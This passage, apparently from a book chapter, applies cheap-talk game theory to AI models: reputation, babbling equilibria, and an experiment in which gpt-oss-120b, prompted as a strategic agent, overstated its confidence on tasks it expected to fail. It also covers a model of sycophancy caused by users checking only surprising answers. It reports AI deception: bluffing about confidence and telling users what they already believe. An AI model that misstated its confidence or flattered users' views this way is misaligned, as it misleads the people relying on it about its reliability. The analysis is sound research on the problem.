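The usual reply to the babbling argument is that people use an assistant more than once. If the driver finds out that she paid for a timing belt on bad advice, she can ignore the next answer, so the prospect of repeat use gives the assistant a reason to be accurate. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses this idea for an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, which can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract. But the adviser can also use a good reputation to mislead the listener, and Sobel describes when this benefits the adviser. According to *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), in Sobel's model and a later one with less well-informed advisers, an adviser whose interests oppose the listener's sometimes tells the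 truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

A user could accept that, since she would still get the truth some of the time. Later work found the less obvious problem that a concern for reputation can make even a well-meaning adviser hide what it knows.

### How a good name can suppress the truth

Sobel assumed that a well-meaning adviser tells the truth, and Morris dropped that assumption. Suppose half of all belts of a certain age need replacing, and an assistant's evidence about a particular belt is right 90 per cent of the time. There is a 20 per cent chance that garages fund the assistant and that it favours replacement regardless of the evidence. Otherwise it wants what the driver wants. On the last question the driver will ever ask, a well-meaning assistant reports its evidence and a garage-funded one always says "replace". By Bayes' rule, hearing "replace" raises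 her probability that the belt is worn from 50 to 77 per cent. If she thought there was a 50 per cent chance of garage funding, it would rise only to 63 per cent. A well-meaning assistant therefore has more influence when its reputation is better.

On an earlier question, this gives the well-meaning assistant a reason to lie. Garage-funded assistants say "replace" more often, so saying it damages the assistant's reputation even if the belt later proves to be worn. If the later questions matter enough, a well-meaning assistant that finds a worn belt will tell her to leave it. She then learns little from "leave it" either, and a garage-funded assistant gains little from saying "replace", which now looks more suspicious. Morris proves that babbling is the only equilibrium for the earlier question once the well-meaning adviser cares enough about its reputation, so the listener learns nothing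 from the advice. This happens even though that adviser wants exactly what the listener wants and the listener learns the truth after each decision.

Morris finds that reputation has two benefits, either of which can outweigh the loss of candour. It restrains the biased adviser, and the early advice helps the listener work out which kind of adviser she has. He also sets aside a harmless version of the same behaviour, in which speakers avoid a suspect phrase but listeners still understand what they mean.

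An adviser may instead want to look competent. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, study an expert whose audience judges ability by comparing the report with what later happens. In their simplest example, with two possible states, the expert reports honestly only if neither state is too likely beforehand. If the expert's evidence is right 80 per cent of the time on average, each state must have a prior probability between 20 and 80 per cent. Suppose that 90 per cent of belts of this age need replacing. A belt that looks sound to the assistant still has a 69 per cent chance of needing replacement, so the assistant has reason to say "replace" whether the belt looks sound or worn, and honest reporting breaks down.

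With richer evidence, the loss is usually partial. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the expert can be fully truthful only in specially balanced cases, but can often convey a coarser version of the evidence. Their earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (1999), describes a setting in which the expert can credibly send at most two messages, which convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength. People may misreport more than the theory requires. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment on this kind of game, found pervasive misreporting even when truthful reporting could be an equilibrium.

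### The Confidence Game

In the models of Morris and of Ottaviani and Sørensen, the listener eventually sees the truth whatever she does. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a user sees how well an AI agent does a task only if she delegates it. An agent that expects to fail can therefore protect its record by persuading her not to use it.

These numbers come from the experiment. A finished task is worth 1 to the user. Doing it herself always works but takes effort worth 0.5, while the agent charges 0.1 and may fail. She gains from delegating only if the agent's chance of success is above 0.6. The agent succeeds at 85 per cent of the tasks that are easy for it and 15 per cent of the hard ones. It observes which kind it faces and reports either high or low confidence.

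The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is. An honest agent reports its true confidence, while a strategic one sends whichever report earns more in fees. Eighty per cent of tasks are easy for an able agent, but only 20 per cent are for a less able one. The user revises both beliefs after each report and after any outcome she sees, and a single event can move them in opposite directions. For example, if she expects strategic agents always to claim high confidence, she will conclude from a low-confidence report that the agent is honest, but she will also think it less likely to be able.

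The game has two rounds. In the last one, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect. If the user delegates only after high reports, it reports high on every task. The value of a high report then depends on the odds that it comes from an easy task and not from a strategic agent bluffing about a hard one:

Ψ = P(easy task) / P(strategic agent and hard task)

The user delegates after a high report if Ψ is at least 1.8, because at those odds her chance of success is exactly 0.6. These are some values for the last round:

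| Belief that agent is honest | Belief that agent is able | Chance of success, no report | Chance of success after a high report | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 5.7 |

The top row lies in the region that Arghal and colleagues call distrust, where the user never delegates, whatever the agent reports. The other rows lie in the region of conditional trust, where there is an equilibrium in which she delegates after a high report but not after a low one. The third row shows that an agent with a modest reputation for ability can reach this region with a strong reputation for honesty. The bottom row also allows blind trust, where in some equilibria the user delegates even after a low report, because the agent seems able enough and honest agents are scarce enough.

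Under both distrust and blind trust, the user acts as she would in a babbling equilibrium, because reports never carry enough information to change her decision. They may still carry some, since honest agents keep telling the truth. Under conditional trust, reports lose only some of their information. A low report in the last round is always true, because only honest agents send one, but a high report is weaker evidence than it would be if every agent were honest. If every agent were strategic, all reports would be high and therefore uninformative.

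### Why honest reporting unravels

Reputation ought to help in the first round, because a strategic agent wants the user to delegate again in the second. Suppose the user therefore believes that strategic agents are honest in the first round, and initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the agent being able.

1. The agent reports high confidence. She concludes that the task is easy for it, and delegates.
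2. The report also raises her belief that the agent is able from 0.5 to 0.8, because able agents have four times as many easy tasks.
3. If the task fails, she puts it down to bad luck, since 15 per cent of easy tasks fail whoever does them. Her beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability do not change.
4. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence, collect the fee and keep the better reputation. If it had reported low confidence, it would have lost the fee and her belief in its ability would have fallen to 0.2.

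A strategic agent would therefore bluff, and the user would be wrong to believe it honest. Because the user trusts the agent, evidence that should have disciplined it fails to do so. Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents do not report truthfully in either round of any equilibrium they consider. They consider only equilibria whose last round could not be made better for both sides. Without that restriction, truthful reports can occur in the first round, but only where they make no difference to the agent's payoff.

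How much a strategic agent bluffs in the first round depends on how a failure would affect its reputation. Suppose the user delegates only after high reports, the numbers above hold, and her belief in the agent's ability is 0.5. If her belief in its honesty is 0.9, she still trusts it after a failure, even if she expects every strategic agent to bluff. Its reputation is then robust, and it bluffs on every hard task however much it values the future. If her belief in its honesty is only 0.5, its reputation is fragile, meaning that it survives a success but not a failure. A bluff then earns the first fee but loses the second with probability 0.85. If the agent puts weight δ on the first fee and 1 − δ on the second, it always bluffs when δ is greater than 0.85(1 − δ), that is, when δ is above about 0.46.

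A more patient agent with a fragile reputation bluffs on only some hard tasks. It cannot stop entirely, because the user would then forgive every failure, which would make bluffing worthwhile again. Arghal and colleagues call a third kind of reputation exposed, meaning that the agent loses it once the user delegates after a high report, even if the task succeeds. An agent with an exposed reputation bluffs every time only if it values the current fee more than the next one.

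The opposite distortion, reporting an easy task as low, is possible only if the user believes that honest agents are in the minority. She must consider a low report at least as good a sign as a high one, and the more honest agents she expects, the less reason she has to do so, because honest agents report every easy task as high.

### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, play the agent. The prompt explained the game, told the model that it was a strategic agent of high ability, and gave it the user's current beliefs and its true chance of success, either 0.85 or 0.15. Because the model knew that chance, it could not give a false report out of ignorance. The team created 100 situations by varying the two beliefs and the weight on the first round. In each situation, they asked for 20 reports on each kind of task, about 4,000 in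 all. No person played the user, and a formula determined the user's behaviour.

The model reported high confidence on 98.3 per cent of the easy tasks and 56 per cent of the hard ones, despite having information that it would probably fail the hard ones. In 75 of the 100 situations, it reported high confidence on at least half of the hard tasks. These reports still carry some information. If half of all tasks were easy and every agent reported this way, a high-confidence report would raise the chance that a task was easy from 50 to 64 per cent. But the chance of success would then be 0.596, just below the 0.6 at which the user starts to gain from delegating, so she would do best to ignore the report.

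The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. In the 16 situations where the user would trust a high report and the first round carried the most weight, the theory predicts that the agent will bluff on every hard task, but the model bluffed on 71.6 per cent of them. It seems to have held back because it misjudged the payoffs. In those it stated before choosing, it put the chance that the user would accept a high report at 68 per cent on average, when she was certain to accept, and it treated robust reputations as if one failure could ruin them.

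A second test used real multiple-choice mathematics questions. The model answered them both with a plain request for its confidence and inside the game, giving 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers that were right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
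| Share right when stated confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled in the game, and stated confidence became a worse predictor of which answers were right. The model expressed complete certainty in 56 per cent of cases. Accuracy also fell, and Arghal and colleagues could not establish why, so the part of the wider gap that came from lower accuracy may have little to do with strategy.

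The experiment shows that a model can distort its confidence when a prompt gives it a motive and a strategic role. It is weaker evidence about ordinary assistants, which are not told that they are strategic or that their reports need not match the truth. The experiment also covered only one model, and the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Across five versions, the share of hard tasks on which the model claimed high confidence ranged from 56 to 86 per cent, and the main version produced the lowest figure. The direction of the distortion is therefore better established than its size.

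### What the bluffing costs the user

Arghal and colleagues combined the measured reports with the model of the user to estimate how much this behaviour harms her. The gains from delegation are how much better off she would be with a fully honest agent than if she did everything herself. A user who takes reports at face value loses 68 per cent of those gains on average.

A rough calculation traces the loss to bluffing on hard tasks. Suppose she is right that half of all agents are honest and half are able. An honest agent would save her 0.25 on each easy task, or 0.125 per round on average. A bluff on a hard task loses her 0.45, and a quarter of all tasks are hard and go to a strategic agent. If strategic agents bluff on 56 per cent of these tasks in the first round and all of them in the second, her expected loss over both rounds is about 0.18, or some 70 per cent of the 0.25 she could have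 gained.

Arghal and colleagues then find that 71 per cent of her loss would remain even if she knew exactly how strategic agents report, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. That knowledge would recover the rest, about a fifth of the original gains. The unrecoverable share of the loss rises with the probability she gives to honesty, from 59 per cent at a probability of 0.1 to 95 per cent at 0.9. A warning to distrust confident answers would therefore help least in populations where honest agents are most common.

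When every agent is strategic and more than 73 per cent are able, a user who knows how agents bluff but underestimates their ability rejects too many good agents. On average, she does worse than a user who believes every report. When fewer than 64 per cent are able, the user who believes every report would be better off without any agent.

These losses are calculated partly from assumptions. The experiment measured only first-round reports. For the second round, where two-thirds of the believer's loss occurs, the team assumed that every strategic agent bluffs on every hard task. They also assumed that less able agents would report as the model did when playing an able one, although in a smaller test the model bluffed less when told that its ability was low.

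### Checking only the surprising answers

Some users check answers, but not all answers equally. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) argues that uneven checking can produce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe. Other explanations attribute sycophancy to training, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, but this model includes no reward for agreement.

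A company advertises its model's reliability on tasks the model does well, such as graduate mathematics. A user asks about something else, where the model is less reliable. She doesn't know this, and the company wants her to believe the model is as good there as advertised. The company commits in advance to a rule for turning the model's best estimate into an answer. She knows the rule, but not whether her answer comes from this weaker model or from one as good as advertised, which would report its best estimate unchanged.

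A best estimate combines what the user already believes with new evidence. If the user expects the value μ₀ and the evidence points to *s*, the best estimate is μ₀ + β(*s* − μ₀), where β lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for more precise evidence. A more precise model's honest answers are therefore further from her expectation, so the company can make the weaker model look better by exaggerating how far its answers are from what she expects.

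Let *t* be the distance of the model's best estimate from her expectation, and *r* the distance that the company's rule reports. Cheng and Reshidi show that the company should choose the rule that minimises a loss with three parts:

Loss = D(*Q*‖*P*) + *D*₀ · E[α] + E[α(*r* − *t*)²] / 2*v*

The first part measures how far the distribution of the model's answers, *Q*, is from the distribution the advertised model would produce, *P*. The second is the damage that checking does even when answers are undistorted. With probability α the user checks and learns the truth, and the weaker model's undistorted answers tend to be further from the truth than she would expect from the advertised model. This lowers her confidence by *D*₀ on average. The third part is the extra damage from distortion, where *v* is the variance of the advertised model's errors.

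If she checks every answer with the same probability, the second part is the same under every rule. The company then balances the benefit of looking bolder against the risk that a check exposes the distortion, and its best rule multiplies *t* by a constant greater than 1. Suppose the driver expects her belt to last another 20,000 miles, while the model's best estimate is 30,000. With β equal to 0.3 for the model and 0.97 for the advertised one, the values that Cheng and Reshidi use in their illustration, these are the answers she would read:

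| Share of answers she checks | Exaggeration factor | Answer she reads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 38,000 miles |
| A quarter | 1.19 | 31,900 miles |
| All | 1.06 | 30,600 miles |

More checking reduces the exaggeration but never eliminates it. A small exaggeration makes the answers look more like the advertised model's in proportion to its size, while the damage from a check grows with the square of that size. The benefit of a small enough exaggeration therefore always exceeds the damage.

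The result changes if she checks surprising answers more often. The second part of the loss now depends on the answer, and the company can reduce it by keeping the model's answers close to what she expects. In the illustration, the chance of a check rises from zero when an answer matches her expectation towards a quarter when it is very surprising. The best rule then pulls about 85 per cent of the model's estimates towards her view and exaggerates the most surprising 15 per cent or so. If the belt estimate were among the 85 per cent, she would read a figure between 20,000 and 30,000.

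No pattern of checking makes truthful reporting the company's best policy. To do that, checks would have to cancel the benefit of exaggeration exactly for every possible answer. The further an answer lies from her expectation, the more typical it is of the advertised model compared with the weaker one, and this ratio grows without limit. The expected damage from checking a truthful answer cannot exceed *D*₀, so it cannot match that growth.

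None of this is babbling, because the rule always turns a higher estimate into a higher answer. A user who knew she had the weaker model could therefore work backwards to its estimate, but she does not know which model she has. If the company reported truthfully, this would not matter, because the answer would be the best available estimate in either case. Once the company distorts the weaker model's answers, she can no longer take a figure at face value, and she loses some information. Without any checks, the exaggeration gives the two models' answers the same distribution, so an answer gives no information about the model's reliability, although it still gives some about the belt.

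Cheng and Reshidi offer their theoretical model partly to explain why sycophancy varies by topic. It predicts that sycophancy fades both where an AI model is almost as good as advertised and where it is very poor. They cite evidence that AI models give in to users' wrong answers more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. This evidence is consistent with their explanation, but also with other explanations based on reliability and checking, and they did not test their theoretical model on data.

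### How much depends on the assumptions

The two-round horizon probably makes reputation look weaker than it is. Arghal and colleagues argue that the second round can represent all later rounds, because the agent always weighs its current fee against its future reputation. But a longer game also produces a longer record. An honest agent's high reports fail 15 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for an able agent that always bluffs. One failure is weak evidence of which type the agent is, but the results of a few dozen delegated tasks would usually distinguish them. The user in the model is also short-sighted and never delegates just to learn about the agent, as a careful buyer might.

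A longer record helps only if she can tell how past tasks turned out. The Confidence Game assumes that she sees whether a delegated task succeeded, but the timing belt is a credence good, so she never finds out whether the work was necessary. She would then not detect a failed bluff, and the penalty that restrains an agent with a fragile reputation would disappear. The game may therefore be too optimistic for the users who are least able to verify answers.

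Cheng and Reshidi take the user's checking as given, and their prediction of sycophancy depends on it. They show that a user who cares only about the accuracy of her estimate and expects truthful answers should check surprising answers less often, because these are more likely to come from the better model. Checking them more makes sense when more is at stake, for instance if others would blame her for an error only when she had departed from the usual course. If the user cannot check at all, their model predicts exaggeration but no sycophancy.

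The sender's objective may matter most. The agent in the Confidence Game earns its fee whether or not it succeeds, and a penalty for confident errors would change its incentives. The company in the sycophancy model cares what the user believes about its product, and not directly whether she chooses it over another. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) shows how much this difference can matter. In its game, a judge hears two speakers and must choose between them. One knows the truth and the other knows nothing, and each wants only to be chosen. The judge's own rough knowledge lets her rule out answers that could not be true.

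If only one answer fits what she knows, she picks that speaker. If both fit, she has to break the tie. Choosing at random with equal odds would encourage the ignorant speaker to give safe, moderate answers, which are more likely to fit. If she instead favors the more extreme answer by the right amount, safe answers lose their advantage and the informed speaker does best by telling the truth. Even with the vaguest knowledge that the model allows, she picks the informed speaker two-thirds of the time.

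Hörner and Onuchic apply this to people who compare two chatbots' answers during training. The result is encouraging for that setting, but it requires at least one of the chatbots to be informed and the judge to be able to rule out some false answers. Like every cheap-talk game, this one has a babbling equilibrium, in which the judge picks at random.

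## The case that informative answers win out

Economists who apply cheap-talk games rarely predict babbling. They typically analyse the most informative equilibrium, as Chen, Kartik and Sobel note in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (2008). One justification is that both sides would choose that equilibrium before the assistant learns the truth. But the assistant speaks after learning it, and for some truths it does better under babbling. In the service-schedule example, the assistant knows what share of the manufacturer's schedule a car needs and wants the driver to buy somewhat more. With a bias of 0.12, it wants a driver whose car needs 38 per cent to buy 50 per cent. She buys that amount if she ignores the assistant, but would buy 63 per cent in the informative equilibrium.

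Anyone arguing against babbling therefore has to explain why it would break down. Some economists argue that a new phrase could disrupt the equilibrium, and others that populations or algorithms would learn to leave it. A third group doubts that people lie as freely as the theory assumes.

### New phrases that deserve belief

*Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (Farrell, 1993) assumes that the sender and listener already share a language. The listener therefore understands the literal meaning of an unexpected phrase, or neologism, and only has to decide whether to believe it. Farrell calls a neologism credible if it is true of exactly those senders who would gain, compared with the equilibrium, from the listener believing it and acting on it. An equilibrium with no credible neologisms is neologism-proof.

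In the belt example, the test confirms what the assistant's unexpected, definite answer suggested. Babbling breaks down when the assistant shares the user's interests, but not when the assistant gains from the user acting regardless of the truth.

The test is too strict when interests only partly overlap. In the service schedule example with a bias of 0.12, the driver buys 50 per cent of the schedule under babbling. The assistant could instead say that the car needs less than 17 per cent. If she believed this, she would buy about 9 per cent, which the assistant prefers to 50 per cent exactly when the statement is true, so babbling fails the test. The informative equilibrium, in which she buys either 13 or 63 per cent, also fails. If the assistant said that the car needs more than 59 per cent and she believed it, she would buy about 80 per cent, which the assistant prefers to 63 per cent exactly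 when the statement is true. Chen and colleagues point out that whenever this example has more than one equilibrium, none is neologism-proof.

A game in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* shows what goes wrong. The sender is one of two types, and its payoff depends on what the receiver believes:

| | Receiver believes type 1 | Receiver believes type 2 | Receiver cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
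| Sender is type 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Sender is type 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Babbling is the only equilibrium. Type 1 would gain if the receiver recognised it, while type 2 would rather keep its payoff of 2 than get 1 by posing as type 1, so the claim "I am type 1" passes Farrell's test. But once type 1 makes this claim, the receiver can infer that a silent sender is type 2, and type 2's payoff from staying silent falls from 2 to 0. Type 2 then does better by making the same claim and getting 1, so the claim is no longer credible.

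The paper's own criterion, persuasiveness, avoids this by comparing whole equilibria. One equilibrium is more persuasive than another if it contains a message that every type sending it would want to switch to from the other equilibrium, either at once or after other types have switched. In the game above, this criterion accepts babbling. If each type gets 3 when the receiver recognises it and 2 when she cannot tell, the criterion selects the informative equilibrium, but it selects babbling if each type gets only 1 when recognised. It cannot single out the most informative equilibrium in the service-schedule game, and in some signalling games the persuasiveness ranking is circular, so no equilibrium ranks highest.

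Some evidence suggests that people reason roughly as Farrell proposed. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, found that subjects played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof. When senders departed from an equilibrium, the credibility of the new phrase predicted how they did so, and receivers seemed to understand why. Farrell's reasoning helps to predict behaviour, even though as a formal test it rejects too many equilibria.

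### A car that needs no work

Chen and colleagues propose a condition, called "no incentive to separate", that at least one equilibrium of the Crawford–Sobel model always satisfies. It concerns only the lowest type of sender, which here is an assistant advising on a car that needs no work. An equilibrium satisfies the condition if this assistant does at least as well as it would if the driver knew the car needed no work.

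With a bias of 0.12, the assistant wants the owner of such a car to buy 12 per cent of the schedule. If she knew the truth she would buy nothing, which is 12 points too little for the assistant. Under babbling she buys 50 per cent, which is 38 points too much, so the assistant would rather reveal the truth and babbling fails the condition. In the informative equilibrium she buys 13 per cent, only one point more than the assistant wants, so the condition holds. Babbling satisfies it only when the bias is at least 0.25, the point at which babbling becomes the only equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that, under a regularity condition that this example meets, only the most informative equilibrium satisfies the condition.

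The lowest type matters because the assistant usually wants to exaggerate a car's needs. Saying the car needs nothing goes against that interest, so the driver has little reason to doubt it. Chen and colleagues also derive the condition from small changes to the game. In one version, there is a slight chance that the sender always tells the truth and a slight chance that the receiver believes everything. In another, lying carries a small penalty. As these changes shrink towards zero, the equilibria approach one that satisfies the condition.

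This derivation covers only equilibria in which the sender never uses a lower message for a higher state. Without that restriction, in a version of the first game with finitely many states and messages, any equilibrium of the original game can be the limit, including babbling. The condition also doesn't rule out babbling when the assistant always wants more, as it might if its company earns money for each minute of conversation. Being taken for the lowest type is the worst outcome for that assistant, so the only equilibrium, which is uninformative, satisfies the condition. The condition also requires a lowest type. There is an obvious one when the question is how much work a car needs, but none when the question is which of five faults it has.

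### How a population could learn a language

These tests identify which equilibrium would survive scrutiny by people who reason about it. Evolutionary models instead rely on trial and error, and strategies that earn more become more common. If talking and listening are free, players are indifferent between babbling and some other strategies, so users' habits can drift until an assistant that shares their interests gains by speaking informatively.

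Karl Wärneryd developed this idea in 1993 for two players with identical preferences, either of whom may turn out to be the sender. As Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen recount in *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), he showed that if players do not randomise, every equilibrium that satisfies a weak form of evolutionary stability is fully informative. Christina Pawlowitsch showed in 2008 that this result can fail when players may randomise, because a population can then get stuck with a poor language even though everyone wants the same thing.

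For example, suppose that a belt is equally likely to be worn, ageing or sound, and that assistants have three phrases. They use the first for both worn and ageing belts, and the second and third interchangeably for sound ones. On hearing the first phrase, some users assume that the belt is worn and others that it is ageing. Users are right two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third under babbling. Assistants could do better by reserving the third phrase for ageing belts, but an assistant that tried this alone would do worse, because users take that phrase to mean that the belt is sound. Pawlowitsch's finding is therefore a better argument that communication will be imperfect than that it will fail completely.

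Ordinary language may help, because its words have a ranking that everyone knows. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) assumes that both sides respect such a ranking, so a car in greater need never gets a lower message, and the driver never responds to a higher message by buying less. Each side then repeatedly chooses its best response to the other's last strategy. With enough messages, and under the same regularity condition as before, play converges to the most informative equilibrium from any starting point.

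With a bias of 0.12 and the two messages "less" and "more", the process could run as follows:

1. The driver ignores both messages and buys 50 per cent. The assistant has nothing to lose, so suppose it says "less" whenever it wants her to buy less than 50 per cent, which means whenever the car needs less than 38.
2. She works this out and buys 19 per cent after "less" and 69 per cent after "more".
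3. The assistant now prefers to say "less" only when the car needs less than 32 per cent.
4. She adjusts again, and the boundary moves to 29 per cent, then 27.5, and eventually to 26, where the informative equilibrium has it.

The convergence doesn't depend on the convenient choice in the first step. If every assistant said "more", the driver would have to read "less", under the order, as a sign that the car needs nothing, and an assistant with a sound car would gain by saying "less".

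All of this assumes that reading takes no effort. In the tipping-point example, where it does, best responses never lead away from babbling, and only a large enough disturbance can carry the population past the tipping point. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, discusses the case where each side learns separately and makes occasional random errors. Such learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer one when neither side is sure what the other will do, even if a different equilibrium would be better for both sides.

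In a game with two strategies on each side, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each side would take by being the only one to leave it. In the tipping-point example, those losses are 0.54 per question for the assistant and 0.48 for the user at the informative equilibrium, a product of about 0.26. At the babbling equilibrium they are 0.06 and 0.12, a product of about 0.007. The informative equilibrium is therefore risk-dominant by a wide margin, though the numbers are invented. If committing lowered the assistant's payoff by 0.5 and reading lowered the user's by 0.36, babbling would be risk-dominant, although both sides would still earn more from the informative equilibrium.

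Random errors would take a long time to end a babbling equilibrium among millions of users, because one in ten would have to start reading answers closely at about the same time. A large company is more likely to disrupt it. If the company's assistant gave more than a fifth of all answers, a single release could make close reading worthwhile, though the company would lose a little on every committed answer until users noticed.

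### A learning algorithm that leaves babbling behind

The most direct evidence on trained senders comes from Calvano and colleagues, who replace the rational sender with a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The payoffs are the same as in the service-schedule example, but the state takes one of 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The algorithm, a simple one called tabular Q-learning, estimates the payoff from each message in each state. It usually sends a message with a high estimate but sometimes sends one at random, and then moves that message's estimate towards the payoff it received. The receiver knows the algorithm's current strategy, including how often it sends random messages, and chooses the average state given the message.

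Suppose first that the algorithm and the receiver have the same interests, and that the algorithm starts by babbling. It sends all 21 messages equally often in every state, and the receiver always chooses 0.5. By chance, the algorithm then starts sending one message twice as often when the state is 0.9. That message is now weak evidence that the state is 0.9, so the receiver responds to it by choosing 0.518. Sending the message in state 0.9 now gives the algorithm a loss of 0.146 instead of 0.160, so it sends the message there even more often. In state 0.1, the loss from sending it rises from 0.160 to 0.175, so the algorithm stops sending it there. Each change makes the message more informative, which leads to further changes in the same direction.

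Calvano and colleagues prove that once the algorithm experiments rarely enough, it can settle only on policies that meet three conditions. States that share a message must be adjacent. The middle state must have its own message, because an uninformative message leads the receiver to choose 0.5, which is exactly right for that state. Neighbouring groups of states may differ in size by at most one.

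These conditions limit how much information the algorithm can withhold. With 21 states, the worst case has the middle state by itself and then groups of one, two, three and four states on either side. The receiver's average squared error is 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 under babbling, so this policy achieves 98 per cent of the possible gain from communication. The guarantee approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows. In 1,000 simulated runs, the algorithm never did worse than the guarantee. These are the shares of the possible gain that it achieved:

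| Algorithm starts with | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 98.0% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Full revelation | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The algorithm never reached full revelation, even when it started there, because it experimented with random messages. Suppose it reports the state truthfully nine times in ten and otherwise picks a message at random. The receiver allows for this by moving her choice towards 0.5, so she answers the message "0" with 0.05 and the message "0.05" with 0.095. When the state is 0.05, the algorithm therefore does better by sending "0", and it begins to send the same message for different states near the ends of the range. In the simulations, random messages had become very rare by the end, but the algorithm had already learned to merge some states during heavy early experimentation. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the early experimentation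 very slowly, the algorithm nearly always reached full revelation.

With a bias above 0.025, the algorithm never settles on any equilibrium of the original game. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, it sent the same message for many of the highest states. For lower states, it kept changing which messages it used. In each state it learned to send the message for a slightly higher one, until it stopped using the lowest message, which then had no particular meaning. It then began using that message for states near the middle, and the cycle continued. Even so, both the algorithm and the receiver did better on average than in the best equilibrium that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows. Slow experimentation works best when interests agree but harmed the algorithm here, so a designer who doesn't know whether interests diverge cannot simply choose it.

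Learning systems have not always communicated this well. In *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, Bhatt and Buro (2021) found that senders and receivers trained separately could settle on poor signalling, even in games where both got the same payoff. In one game with three states, the receiver learned an inferior action for one state. When the sender instead chose the message from which a receiver could best infer the state, the pairs found the best policy in nearly every run. Earlier researchers had given senders extra rewards for messages that changed what receivers did, or had rewarded senders for informative messages and receivers for using them. The need for such rewards suggests that separately trained agents did not reliably use the channel without them.

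### What the receiver has to know

Unlike Bhatt and Buro's receiver, Calvano and colleagues' receiver never has to learn what a message means, because she always knows the sender's current policy. Calvano and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that people can often detect an algorithm's experiments from the outcomes they see. They also show that their results hold if the receiver has to learn, as long as she learns faster than the algorithm.

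A driver who never finds out whether her belt needed replacing cannot learn this way at any speed. The first step out of babbling depends on her moving from 0.5 to 0.518 after the sender slightly changes how it uses one message. Even if she learned the truth after every answer, she would need about 280 answers containing that message before the sampling error was as small as the change. If she keeps choosing 0.5, every message earns the sender the same payoff, so it learns nothing. Calvano and colleagues themselves suspect that communication would be worse, and might collapse into babbling, if the receiver lagged behind the sender.

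The algorithm's reward also has to depend on the truth. The algorithm reinforced the message in state 0.9 because its payoff rose when the receiver's choice moved closer to 0.9. If the reward were a rating from someone who did not know the state, a better choice would earn no more than a worse one, and this reinforcement would not start. The 98 per cent guarantee therefore applies to systems that learn from results, and gives little reason to expect informative answers from an assistant that learns from the approval of people who cannot check them.

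Ordinary language could supply part of the missing knowledge. In a variation of the simulations, some receivers took every message at face value. The algorithm still communicated well, and it also learned to use messages in their natural sense. Users who read an assistant's words literally would likewise respond to them from the start, even if they never learned the assistant's policy. But in that variation the other receivers still knew the policy, and the algorithm still learned from true payoffs.

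### When lying has a price

Navin Kartik's model of lying costs, published in 2009, drops the assumption that a false statement is as easy to make as a true one. In the version that Chen and colleagues describe, the sender's payoff is

*U*(*a*, ω) − *k* · *C*(*m*, ω)

where *U* is its usual payoff from action *a* in state ω. *C* is smallest when the message *m* is the truth and grows as the message moves away from it, and *k* sets how much this matters. When *k* is zero, the game is cheap talk. A very small *k* is one of the changes that point to the most informative equilibrium in the service-schedule game. Senders in that equilibrium still exaggerate, but receivers allow for it.

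A penalty for lying can prevent babbling even when the assistant gains 1 whenever the user acts. Suppose the assistant loses *k* whenever it marks a wrong answer as sound or a right one as doubtful. If the user ignored these marks, the assistant would mark every answer truthfully, because a lie would lose it *k* and gain it nothing. The marks would then be informative and the user would do better to follow them, so babbling cannot be an equilibrium for any *k* above zero.

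How much the user benefits depends on the lying cost *k*. If *k* is above 1, which is the assistant's gain from deceiving her, lying is never worthwhile. She acts on every answer marked sound and gets the full 0.6. If *k* is below 1, the assistant marks three-quarters of its wrong answers as sound. An answer marked sound is then right exactly two-thirds of the time, which leaves her indifferent, and she acts on a share *k* of such answers. Her average payoff is 0, as it was under babbling, even though the assistant's words are now informative.

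Experiments suggest that many people hold back from lying. They reveal more than the theory predicts, even in games played only once. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* cites Cai and Wang (2006) among the studies that found this pattern, known as overcommunication. An aversion to lying would explain it, but so would a failure to work out the best lie. Receivers are less consistent. Some trust messages too much, while others give them too little weight because they dislike risk or distrust senders in general. The more cautious receivers matter for the babbling argument because a sender gains little from honesty if the receiver has already decided to disregard the message.

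An assistant does not inherit these subjects' conscience, so any aversion to lying has to come from its training. Language models also reveal more than the theory predicts when they play such games, which is consistent with such an aversion. But other rewards can easily outweigh it, as happened in the simulated shop.

### Where the conditions hold

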